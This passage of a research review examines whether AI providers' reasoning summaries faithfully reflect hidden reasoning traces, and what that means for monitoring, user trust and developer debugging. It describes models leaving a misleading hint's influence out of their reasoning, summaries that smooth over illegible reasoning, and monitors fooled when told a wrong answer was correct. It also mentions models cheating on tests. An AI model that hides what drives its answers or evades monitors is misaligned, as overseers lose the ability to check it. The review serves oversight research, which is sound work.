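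These percentages depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A 10-point difference between two studies of the same model may therefore come entirely from how each study classified its cases.

Traces are still much more informative than answers. In a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that someone who reads only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledges a misleading hint's influence. Models almost never mentioned a hint in the answer alone. Customers who can't read the trace can therefore usually learn about such an influence only from the summary. In 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the trace nor the answer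 mentioned the hint, so even a perfect summary would not reveal it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes a trace to help the model produce an output that scores well. A monitor uses the same text for a different purpose. Ordinary training gives the model no reason to keep a detail that only the monitor needs, so a trace may omit what caused the answer.

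Another explanation is that the model settles on an answer early and then writes a justification for it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes two ways to test for this. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity while it is still writing. They can also interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. If both methods give the final answer long before the trace reaches it, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer.

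However, early commitment can't explain every omission. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases in which two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, gave the hinted answer only when they wrote a trace rather than answering directly. In these cases, the models can't have been merely justifying an answer they would have given anyway, yet monitoring was still imperfect.

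### Summaries compared with recovered traces

Testing whether a summary is faithful requires comparing it with the hidden reasoning, which customers can't see. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* directly compares summaries with reasoning traces that outside researchers had recovered. The sample is small, with 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each for a different problem from the 2025 AIME. The researchers used language models to find possible discrepancies, then inspected every trace and its summary themselves.

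The summaries had to leave a lot out. On a separate set of programming problems, Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the traces, so a 2,000-token trace would have a summary of about 400 tokens.

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model gave the answer before deriving it. The researchers counted eight summaries that also put the answer first. This is evidence that the summaries are faithful, because a summarizer that always tidied up the reasoning would have moved the answer to the end, where readers expect it.

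When the answer comes before the written calculation, the calculation can't have produced it. The model may have remembered the answer, since the 2025 problems and their solutions were public, or worked it out internally without writing anything down. The trace alone doesn't show which. From a summary that preserves the order, readers can infer that the written steps didn't produce the answer, which is as much as they could learn from the trace.

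#### A check that reads like a derivation

In the ninth case, the summary differs from the trace by one phrase. The problem asks for the area of a rectangle inside a circle of radius 6, given that two triangles have equal areas. Opus begins its trace with the answer, 293, and continues, "Let me verify by computing." In the summary, this becomes "Let me set up coordinates."

The calculation that follows is the same in both texts. The model calls half the rectangle's width x and half its height y. The equal triangles give

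x(12 − y) = y(24 − x), so x = 2y.

The corners lie on the circle, so x² + y² = 36 and therefore y² = 36/5. The area is 4xy = 8y² = 288/5, and the required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 293.

The summary of this trace also opens with "The answer is 293", so a careful reader could suspect that the model already knew the answer. But it is no longer clear from the summary that the calculation is a check. A reader who wanted to know whether Opus could solve the problem without remembering the answer might take the calculation as proof that it could.

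The paper gives a clearer example of the same error, a problem about the shortest total distance from a point to the corners of a pentagon. Opus starts its trace with "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60." It works out some of the lengths, then tries again to recall the answer, attributes the problem to the wrong year and considers 387. The summary opens with the law of cosines and moves steadily through the side lengths. Readers of that opening would not know that the model had begun with the right answer and then doubted it.

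The paper doesn't specify whether the pentagon is one of the nine. If it is, its summary seems to be a worse failure than the one the researchers single out. But it may come from a trace outside the 18.

#### A guess reported as a definite value

In another Opus trace, the problem is to find a + b, where a√b is the area of a region of a plane. The model again starts with the answer, 510. It then tries to recall the area, writing 225√3/2 with a question mark, before starting to "compute properly". The calculation gives a triangle with corners at (−1, −1, 77), (−1, 38, 38) and (25, 25, 25) and an area of 507√3, so a + b is 507 + 3 = 510, which matches the initial answer.

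The summary keeps the correct calculation but also states the discarded guess as a value, without its question mark, so it gives two incompatible areas for one triangle. The first can't be right, because 225 and 3 don't add up to 510, but a reader who doesn't check may assume that the model made a mistake and later corrected it, when it had only been guessing.

The error does no harm here because the summary later gives the right area. It would matter more if the summary ended with the guess. Suppose a model helping with a tax return writes "allowance is 12,000? look it up", and the summary gives the allowance as 12,000. The user would not see that the figure needed checking.

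#### A summary of the closing remarks

The third error comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the problem, the letters A to L are randomly divided into six pairs. Each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are then listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

The model counts two cases in its trace. If G is the second letter of the last word, the word must be FG and the other five words must start with A to E, which gives 5! = 120 arrangements. If G comes first, it has five possible partners with 360 arrangements each, or 1,800 in all. The total is 1,920 favorable arrangements out of 10,395, which simplifies to 128/693, so the answer is 128 + 693 = 821. The trace ends with a few notes on how to present the solution.

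The summary covers only those notes. It describes the user's wish for a step-by-step approach and the importance of clarity, under the heading "Formulating steps". It contains none of the counting and no mathematical result, so a reader could not use it to check the answer or find a mistake.

The summary also adds enthusiasm. It describes the step-by-step approach as "a great way to clarify things", while the model's own note at that point is "Need step by step." This is harmless, but a reader might take the enthusiasm for the model's own.

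The researchers think these errors are consistent with a weaker model summarizing a stronger model's reasoning. That would explain why a summarizer might miss the main idea of a mathematical argument. It explains the formatting summary less well, since even a weak model should identify that most of the text is about counting letters. The summarizer may have received only the end of the trace, or given too much weight to the part that mentions the user, but only OpenAI could check this.

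### Smoothing over illegible reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol's trace for the letter problem is hard to read because it consists of fragments, such as "gcd no. m+n821", and leaves out many connecting words. The summary uses complete, friendly sentences. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* treats this difference as a form of unfaithfulness in itself, because the summary makes illegible reasoning look clear.

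A summary can make illegible reasoning read smoothly, which may suit a customer who wants a quick explanation. But the illegibility is important information for someone who monitors the model, because people can't check reasoning they can't follow. If each new version of a model produced a less readable trace, its summaries could stay equally fluent, and customers wouldn't notice the change.

Legibility also affects automated monitors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how well a weak model could judge whether other models' traces were correct. In one comparison, the weak model did better with traces from GPT-OSS-20B than with traces from a larger model in the same family, which solved more problems but wrote less legibly. A summarizer could in principle help such a monitor by translating a difficult trace into plain language, but it would have to keep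 the trace's mistakes. A summarizer that doesn't understand the trace may replace them with something that sounds reasonable.

Customers have had trouble telling whether the model or the summarizer made the reasoning they see clear. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, someone noticed that Claude's displayed reasoning was easy to read and wondered whether Claude reasons differently from OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose traces had a reputation for drifting into gibberish. A reply pointed out that Anthropic no longer said in its system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it summarized only long traces, so it was probably summarizing more of them. The summarizer could therefore have produced the readable text. A readable summary also doesn't necessarily help people solve problems. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) found that people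 who saw summaries did about as well on reasoning problems as people who saw only the answers.

### How much the comparison can support

The comparison shows that summaries from both companies can misrepresent a trace, but not how often they do. With only 18 Opus traces, the true share that start with the answer could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 74%. Summaries showed this for eight of the nine traces that did, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%. The researchers give no such counts for GPT-5.6 Sol and no overall error rate for either model.

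Mathematics is also an unusual test. AIME problems have short, definite answers that a model may have seen in training, which probably makes it more likely to begin with the answer. A model could not have memorized the answer to a task that nobody has solved before. Readers can also repair a mathematical summary that omits a step fairly easily by redoing the calculation, but they can't reconstruct why an agent decided to delete a file from the result alone.

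The researchers kept only traces whose recovered length was within 5% of the number of reasoning tokens reported by the API. This filter excluded copies with large gaps, but it may have favored certain kinds of trace. The two 2025 AIME exams contain 30 problems in total. If the researchers tried all 30, they left out 12 traces from Opus and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose summaries could have been better or worse.

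A matching length doesn't prove that the words match, either. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed that the recovered traces are accurate, so a mistake in the recovery could look like a mistake in the summary. The guess about the triangle's area depends heavily on a question mark, and the check that became a derivation depends on one phrase, so a small recovery error could have produced either example. The formatting summary is the most secure example because no small error could have inserted the whole count of letter pairs into the trace, though it is also the summary that a reader would most easily recognize as useless.

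Anthropic and OpenAI could remove most of these doubts, because they hold the original traces. They could take a few thousand and measure two rates for each kind of content, such as doubts, hints or abandoned methods:

omission rate = share of traces containing it whose summaries leave it out

invention rate = share of traces without it whose summaries include it

Tests of faithfulness would need to measure both how often summaries omit doubts that appear in the hidden reasoning and how often they report doubts that don't. A summarizer that wrote "the model had some doubts" every time would never omit a doubt, but readers couldn't use its summaries to decide which answers to double-check.

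### Monitoring a model from its summaries

An incomplete summary, like an incomplete trace, can still be useful to a monitor if it keeps the sentences that reveal misbehavior. Few studies have examined how well monitors perform with summaries, which is a separate question from how faithful the summaries are.

In *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* (2026), Algaba and colleagues had readers with access to different amounts of information predict whether a model's answer was correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues report in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) that the benefit of adding a summary or a trace in that study varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether it could see the original question. A single figure for how much of a trace's value a summary preserves would therefore be misleading. Yeadon and colleagues also caution that a reader can predict correctly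 partly from how hard the question looks, without understanding the reasoning.

Their own experiment shows how easily this kind of test can go wrong. Three leading models wrote numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. They wrote these solutions for a reader, so the solutions were not hidden traces. Eight models, including one of those three, then acted as monitors and looked for the first false step. The monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing would score 0.5.

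The monitors flagged more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but they hadn't become better at checking the reasoning. They could catch a wrong answer by comparing it with the correct one, and there was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a mistake.

Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer in a flawed solution was correct. The share of flawed solutions these monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the real answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Strong monitors were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, for example, flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one.

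A monitor could score well just by judging whether the conclusion looks right. This is a particular concern with summaries, which are likely to keep the conclusion and drop the steps. To find out whether a monitor can detect bad reasoning from a summary, researchers would need to evaluate it on many cases where bad reasoning led to an acceptable result, such as when a model cheats on a test and passes.

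They would also need to test the same monitor with the trace, because a monitor can fail even when it has all the information. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models review another model's analyses of whether code was secure. The jury saw the code, the model's full trace and answer, and the reference answer, and had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the models reviewed, the jury's labels were right 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

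In one case, the model under review claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C language, could make a program write past the memory it had reserved. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but it is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. If the jury had read summaries, it would have been easy to blame the summarizer for the failure.

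A fair test would compare a monitor's accuracy with the answer alone (A), with the answer and summary (S), and with the answer and full trace (T):

share of the trace's benefit kept = (S − A) / (T − A)

If the three scores were 60%, 68% and 80%, the summary would keep 8 of the 20 percentage points that the trace adds, or 40%. The formula works only if the trace raises the score. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor correctly identified when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. In that case T equals A, so the test can't measure how much a summary keeps.

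OpenAI has most of what it needs to compare how well monitors work with its summaries and with the full reasoning traces. In 2025 it introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to measure how monitorable its models' traces are. It could give the same monitors the summaries instead and publish the difference in results.

Research on shorter traces gives a rough idea of what compression can lose. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. They had another model rate each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning behind the output. Their monitorability score is the square root of coverage × legibility, so a trace that scores 4 for coverage but 1 for legibility gets 2.

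| Test | Before | After training for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 3.794 | 3.480 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 3.869 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects | 3.958 | 3.872 |

The declines are modest, and Anwar and colleagues reversed part of them. With further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output, the model regained 56.3% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. The content of a short text evidently matters as well as its length. Training a summarizer to keep the information monitors need might likewise make its summaries more useful without making them much longer. But in this experiment the reasoning model wrote the shorter text itself, and a separate summarizer can make mistakes that a model shortening its own reasoning wouldn't.

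### What outside evaluators can conclude

Hiding traces has affected which models outsiders study. The 12 models Young studied all have published weights, as do the models whose traces Li and colleagues analyzed and the one Anwar and colleagues trained to be brief. Evidence about trace faithfulness is therefore accumulating fastest for models whose traces anyone can read. It may not apply to the closed models that most people use, because the results varied so much even among open ones.

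Researchers who study closed models may get too little text to work with. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models used roughly 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, but the summary was blank in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt setting. The researchers assessed only the final answers, because even the summaries they received might not have matched the reasoning. As a result, they could not say whether a model had reached a sound legal conclusion for sound reasons.

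Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a model's reasoning should state which text they examined, and label each link behind the claim as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose an evaluator looks for cheating and finds no sign of it:

| Claim | Evaluator who read summaries | Evaluator who read raw traces |
|---|---|---|
| The text they read contains no sign of cheating | Supported, if their monitor is reliable | Supported, if their monitor is reliable |
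| The trace contains no sign of cheating | Assumes that the summaries are faithful | Supported, if their monitor is reliable |
| The model didn't cheat | Assumes that the summaries and traces are faithful | Assumes that the traces are faithful |

An evaluator with access to the raw traces no longer has to assume that the summaries match them, but still has to assume that the traces reflect how the model reached its answer. The evaluator could also measure how often the summaries omit or invent something, and publish those rates without publishing the traces. Customers would then have some idea of how far to trust the summaries they receive.

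## What summaries do for the people who read them

Most people who read a reasoning summary want to finish a task, not audit the model. A summary may help them finish it even if it misreports part of the trace.

A summary could be called helpful if readers solve more problems with it, catch more of the model's errors, trust the model to the right degree, or simply like having it on the screen. So far, experiments give much better evidence that readers like summaries than that summaries help in the other three ways. A company that measures only whether readers like its summaries could conclude that they work even if they have no other benefit.

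### Calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* when a reader relies on a model as far as its performance deserves. Getting the overall level right isn't enough. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and three readers decide which answers to accept:

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth accepts 70% at random | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 |
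| Omar accepts 90% at random | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 66 |
| Lena accepts 70 answers after checking | 65 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 90 |

Ruth's overall trust matches the model's accuracy exactly, but she can't tell good answers from bad ones, and 30% of the answers she accepts are wrong. Omar can't tell them apart either, and 30% of the answers he accepts are also wrong. He makes more correct decisions than Ruth only because this model is usually right. If it were right 30% of the time, he would make 34 correct decisions and she would make 42. Lena accepts as many answers as Ruth, but only 7% of hers are wrong.

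A summary that made Ruth more like Omar would raise her trust without making it better calibrated, and a survey question about trust couldn't detect the problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that researchers often measure trust as a general attitude, whereas measuring calibration requires comparing people's judgments with the system's performance in individual cases.

### Ten logic problems

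Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window alongside. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. The third saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the ten problems so that the AI got five right, which meant that someone who always copied it would score 5. They registered their predictions in advance, including that both kinds of reasoning text would raise scores.

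| Average result | Answer only (187 people) | Summary (189) | Full trace (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made no measurable difference to scores. The gap of 0.07 problems is 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people). With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between a loss of 0.4 problems and a gain of 0.2, so a large benefit on problems like these is unlikely. The summary group also took longer, averaging 59 minutes against 43, though they spent part of that time answering extra questions about the reasoning.

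Summaries raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations and the rating for interest and excitement by 0.45. The AI was right equally often in both groups, so greater accuracy does not explain the extra trust.

The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, a medium-sized effect of 0.54 standard deviations. It also scored 0.48 standard deviations below the summary group. These results are harder to interpret because the answers and summaries came from GPT-5, but the researchers had to use the open model gpt-oss-20b for the full traces. The two models were equally accurate on these problems, but they may have made different mistakes or written in different styles. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people time to think. The experiment can't separate the effect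 of the trace's length from the effect of changing models. The comparison between summaries and answers alone doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 wrote both.

People in every group overestimated their scores, by 1.74 problems with answers alone, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. People also rated their confidence after each problem on a scale from 0 to 100. In the summary group, confidence was only 6.2 points higher on problems people got right than on those they got wrong, about the same as the 6.5 points in the answer-only group. Summaries therefore didn't help people work out which of their answers to check.

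People who enjoyed the display more also tended to overestimate themselves more, even after the researchers controlled for trust. This correlation doesn't prove that a pleasant display causes overconfidence.

Readers used the summaries in different ways. In the summary group, 28.6% described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's, while 27.5% mostly took the AI's answer. One person who compared answers wrote, "If I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer". Fernandes and colleagues suggest that products should encourage such comparison by asking users what they think while the model is still reasoning. They didn't test the idea, and an earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt it would be enough.

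### When the reader knows more than the model

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a brief or longer version of the AI's reasoning, which the researchers had condensed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's output to resemble what commercial chatbots display.

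For the first 20 candidates, everyone had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

| With the extra score | No reasoning | Brief | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy over the first 20 candidates, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

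People who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of information that only they had, even though they had already committed to a decision and knew exactly what the AI was missing. The effect is small, since a loss of two percentage points over 20 candidates is less than half a decision. Shortening the reasoning didn't remove the effect, which suggests that summaries may not remove it either.

Showing the reasoning also raised agreement on the first 20 candidates, but there it made people slightly more accurate, because the AI judged better when both had the same information. Omar's extra trust helped him for the same reason. A provider can't easily predict which situation a user is in, since the user may know things that never appear in the conversation.

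### Catching wrong answers

A more direct test is to show people right and wrong answers and see which they accept. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Twenty-five people saw each display, and each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

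| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer, with arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and summaries can create false trust, but their figures don't support this, because the people who saw only the answer accepted the largest share of wrong ones. Summaries look slightly better than no explanation, but people judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers with each display, so differences of a few points could be chance. All four groups did poorly on a task where guessing would be wrong half the time.

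The ratings are more troubling, because readers who found a summary helpful were much more likely to accept the AI's answer but no more accurate in judging it. They accepted the answer 77.3% of the time when they said the summary had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 25.0% of the time when they said it hadn't. Their judgments were accurate 57.0% and 58.3% of the time, respectively.

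Readers also have trouble noticing what is missing, which matters because every summary leaves things out. In Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in some of the texts. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of texts that had none, so some of the 39.4% were probably false alarms. These texts were full-length arguments, and a missing step may be even harder to notice in a summary, where readers expect gaps.

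### Preferred formats and useful ones

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out an AI's reasoning. The researchers recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the texts for problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and they inserted a single error into some of the texts.

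| Format | Favorite of | Correct texts wrongly flagged | Errors located | Willingness to rely on it, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
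| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The remaining participants had no overall favorite among the six formats. More people chose the plan than any other format, yet participants located far more errors and raised fewer false alarms with plain steps than with the plan. They were also more willing to rely on the plan than on the series of smaller problems, even though errors were much easier to locate in the smaller problems. The largest group said the smaller problems made errors easiest to locate. Participants did locate 90.5% of the errors in that format, but they also flagged more correct texts there than in any other format.

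With 50 participants, a few people could change these differences. The plan beat plain steps by 13 votes to 11. If about half the participants saw a correct text in each format, roughly three people account for the gap between the lowest and highest false-alarm rates. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, so spotting an error in one could reveal the error in another. The trust ratings can't show whether readers would have relied less on a wrong answer, because the AI's original answer was right on every problem.

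None of the six formats was a summary. But Google's and OpenAI's summaries organize the reasoning under headings, so they look more like the plan than like plain steps. If the result holds up in larger studies, readers could like these tidier summaries but have more trouble finding errors in them.

### Text that trains models well and tires readers

Raw traces have the opposite problem. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small open models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. The training text was DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short, correct derivations produced by an algorithm. The raw traces gave the best results for three of the four models. For each type of text, they then asked 25 people to rate five examples.

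Readers liked the raw traces least. They rated the traces 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.87 and 2.04 for the summaries. The algorithm's derivations got the highest ratings for clarity on most questions but were among the worst training material.

Such impressions can prove little. When asked whether the reasoning was free of major gaps, readers gave the summaries 4.54 out of 5 and the raw traces 3.33. The summarizer had instructions to stay under 100 words, so the summaries must have left out much of what the longer traces contained, and readers seem to have judged how smoothly the text ran instead.

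Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and write separate explanations for users. This is reasonable for casual readers. It also suggests that a company can hide the text most useful to someone copying its model without most readers missing it. But the study didn't test whether the raw traces would help someone looking for a fault.

A display can please people even if it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Some versions displayed a "thinking" note for five seconds before replying, but the note only stated an aim, such as giving supportive or expert guidance. Every version produced its advice from the same instructions, yet participants described the chatbot without a note as less warm and less engaging.

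### Commercial products, developers and time

Only Fernandes and colleagues' experiment used a commercial provider's own summaries. Palod and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarize DeepSeek-R1's traces, as did Bhambri and colleagues, who limited the summaries to 100 words, far fewer than the roughly 440 in a typical GPT-5.4 mini summary. Fernandes and colleagues placed the summary directly in the chat, whereas ChatGPT usually keeps it in a panel that users can choose to open. Because GPT-5's traces are hidden, they also couldn't test whether inaccurate summaries did more harm than accurate ones.

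Developers debugging their own systems may behave differently from paid volunteers. They know what the program should do, and they can run it again to test a suspicion. In Palod's experiment, people who said they already knew the answer judged the AI correctly 79.2% of the time with a summary and 80.0% with the answer alone. That subgroup was small, but what people already knew seems to have mattered more than the summary.

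Research on coding agents is closer to a developer's work, and its results are mixed. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that people were faster and more accurate at answering questions about an agent's work, including where it had gone wrong, when they used an organized display instead of the coding tool's own logs. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. Summaries of the actions were shorter but could hide errors. A new interface raised people's confidence most when they were wrong.

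*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews interviews with 17 developers, which suggest that they spot-check an agent's work rather than read all of it. A summary could help them choose what to check, but could lead them to the wrong part of the work if it leaves out the faulty step. Developers have said what they want from reasoning text, but none of these experiments timed them finding a fault in their own software with the raw trace, the summary or neither.

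The effects might also change with use. The main experiments each tested people in a single session, and Chen and colleagues gave participants no feedback between decisions, so they could not learn when the reasoning had misled them. Someone who uses the same model every day might learn which summaries to doubt, or might stop reading them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a study of four software engineers in which attention to the assistant's work declined during a single task.

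## How developers and researchers have judged hidden reasoning

Without an experiment on developers debugging their own software, the main evidence about the problems hidden traces cause them is what they have written in public. Forum posts show which problems occur and sometimes how they arise, but not how common they are, because people with nothing to complain about rarely post.

### The Gemini protest

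Until May 2025, anyone who tried Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio could read its raw reasoning trace as it appeared. When Google replaced the traces with summaries, the first complaint in the thread *Massive Regression* called the change "a fundamental downgrade" and received 107 likes. Google's first reply asked developers what they had used the raw thoughts for. Many gave detailed answers, though one resented having to plead for a feature Google had already removed.

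Developers most often used the traces to find mistakes in their own prompts. One developer in *Massive Regression* had often noticed from the trace that Gemini had subtly misunderstood a request, or had failed to process a document and then answered as if it had found it. Such errors may not be apparent from the answer, but a user who sees them in the trace can stop the response and reword the request. Other developers used the traces to tune agents or to decide which parts of a long conversation to delete. Some liked how candid the traces were. A trace might include a comment that the user was mistaken and that Gemini would stay polite, and the answer would then leave out the criticism.

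By these accounts, the summaries were a poor replacement. They repeatedly described the model as thinking about the request, and one developer in *Massive Regression* saw the same paragraph two or three times in a row.

In a second reply in *Massive Regression*, Google accepted that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed, especially for debugging prompts. A product manager then promised early notice of future changes, but explained this change only by saying that teams sometimes "have to weigh a lot of pros and cons" (*Massive Regression*). Developers asked what the cons were, and why Google couldn't let each user choose the raw trace, a summary or neither.

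Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest answer in *Massive Regression*, no earlier than May 31. He wrote that summaries improved the Gemini app because very few people read the thoughts there. He said raw thoughts were clearly valuable to developers and called bringing them back to AI Studio "something we can explore". He could also imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more of their work while reasoning.

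This explains the change to the app but not to AI Studio. Kilpatrick wrote that developers' needs were why Google had kept raw thoughts in AI Studio after removing them from the API. One developer asked why, in that case, Google had now removed them from AI Studio too. Others suspected that Google wanted to prevent distillation, which Kilpatrick's reply didn't mention.

Some of the protesters also blamed the summaries for worse answers. The summaries are an unlikely cause, because Google produces them afterwards and the model still reasons with its full trace. Many of the protesters also disliked a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from earlier in May, and Kilpatrick confirmed that Google had received many reports of it doing worse on certain tasks. The two changes came within weeks of each other, so the protesters could easily confuse their effects.

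Google has not reversed the decision, and at the end of 2026 its documentation still offers developers no raw traces.

### Missing summaries at OpenAI

OpenAI's customers complained about blank summaries rather than the loss of raw traces, which they had never had. One o3 response contained 12 blank summaries, according to *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*.

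The developers mostly wanted the summaries for their own users. One developer's users sometimes waited minutes at a generic loading screen. Another wanted to show users, particularly those skeptical of AI, what the product had done and why. A third always turned summaries off because reading them would leave no time for anything else.

OpenAI's support added to developers' frustration with blank summaries. Two developers suspected that an AI was answering their emails, and a staff member advised them to ask the bot for a human. The forum also listed the topic as resolved while people were still reporting blank summaries. OpenAI expects summaries to be blank occasionally, so developers can't promise users a summary with every answer.

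### The Claude Code dispute

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to lose access to reasoning text they had been able to read. In one heavy user's records, all of it was visible until March 4 and none after March 11. That user, benvanik, had Claude write an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions and published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis linked the loss of the text to a sharp fall in quality. Claude had read 6.6 files per edit before the decline, but only 2.0 by mid-March.

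benvanik could estimate how much Claude was reasoning even when the text was hidden, because longer reasoning comes with a longer encrypted signature. In 7,146 blocks that contained both the reasoning text and a signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of reasoning text |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 characters |
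| From March 12, with the text hidden | 600 characters |

Most of the drop therefore came before Anthropic hid the text, so hiding it can't have been the main cause. Hiding the text did make the drop harder for users to see, as benvanik also argued.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. He wrote that most people didn't look at the reasoning and that leaving out the summaries made the program faster. Users could turn them back on with a setting. He also named two changes that did affect how much Claude reasoned. Since February 9, the newest model had set its own reasoning length, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium. The first change fits the table well, since the estimates drop after February 8. However, benvanik had also gone from running a few sessions at a time to ten or more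 on some days, which could have affected the other quality measures.

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the product had become worse for three reasons. One was the lower default effort. Another was an instruction to write less, which contributed to a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's tests. The third was a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude continued with less and less of the reasoning behind its choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because a separate change to how it displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

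Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, observed that users' complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Users were better at noticing the problems than at identifying the cause, and with the reasoning hidden they had little to check their theories against.

#### The empty logs

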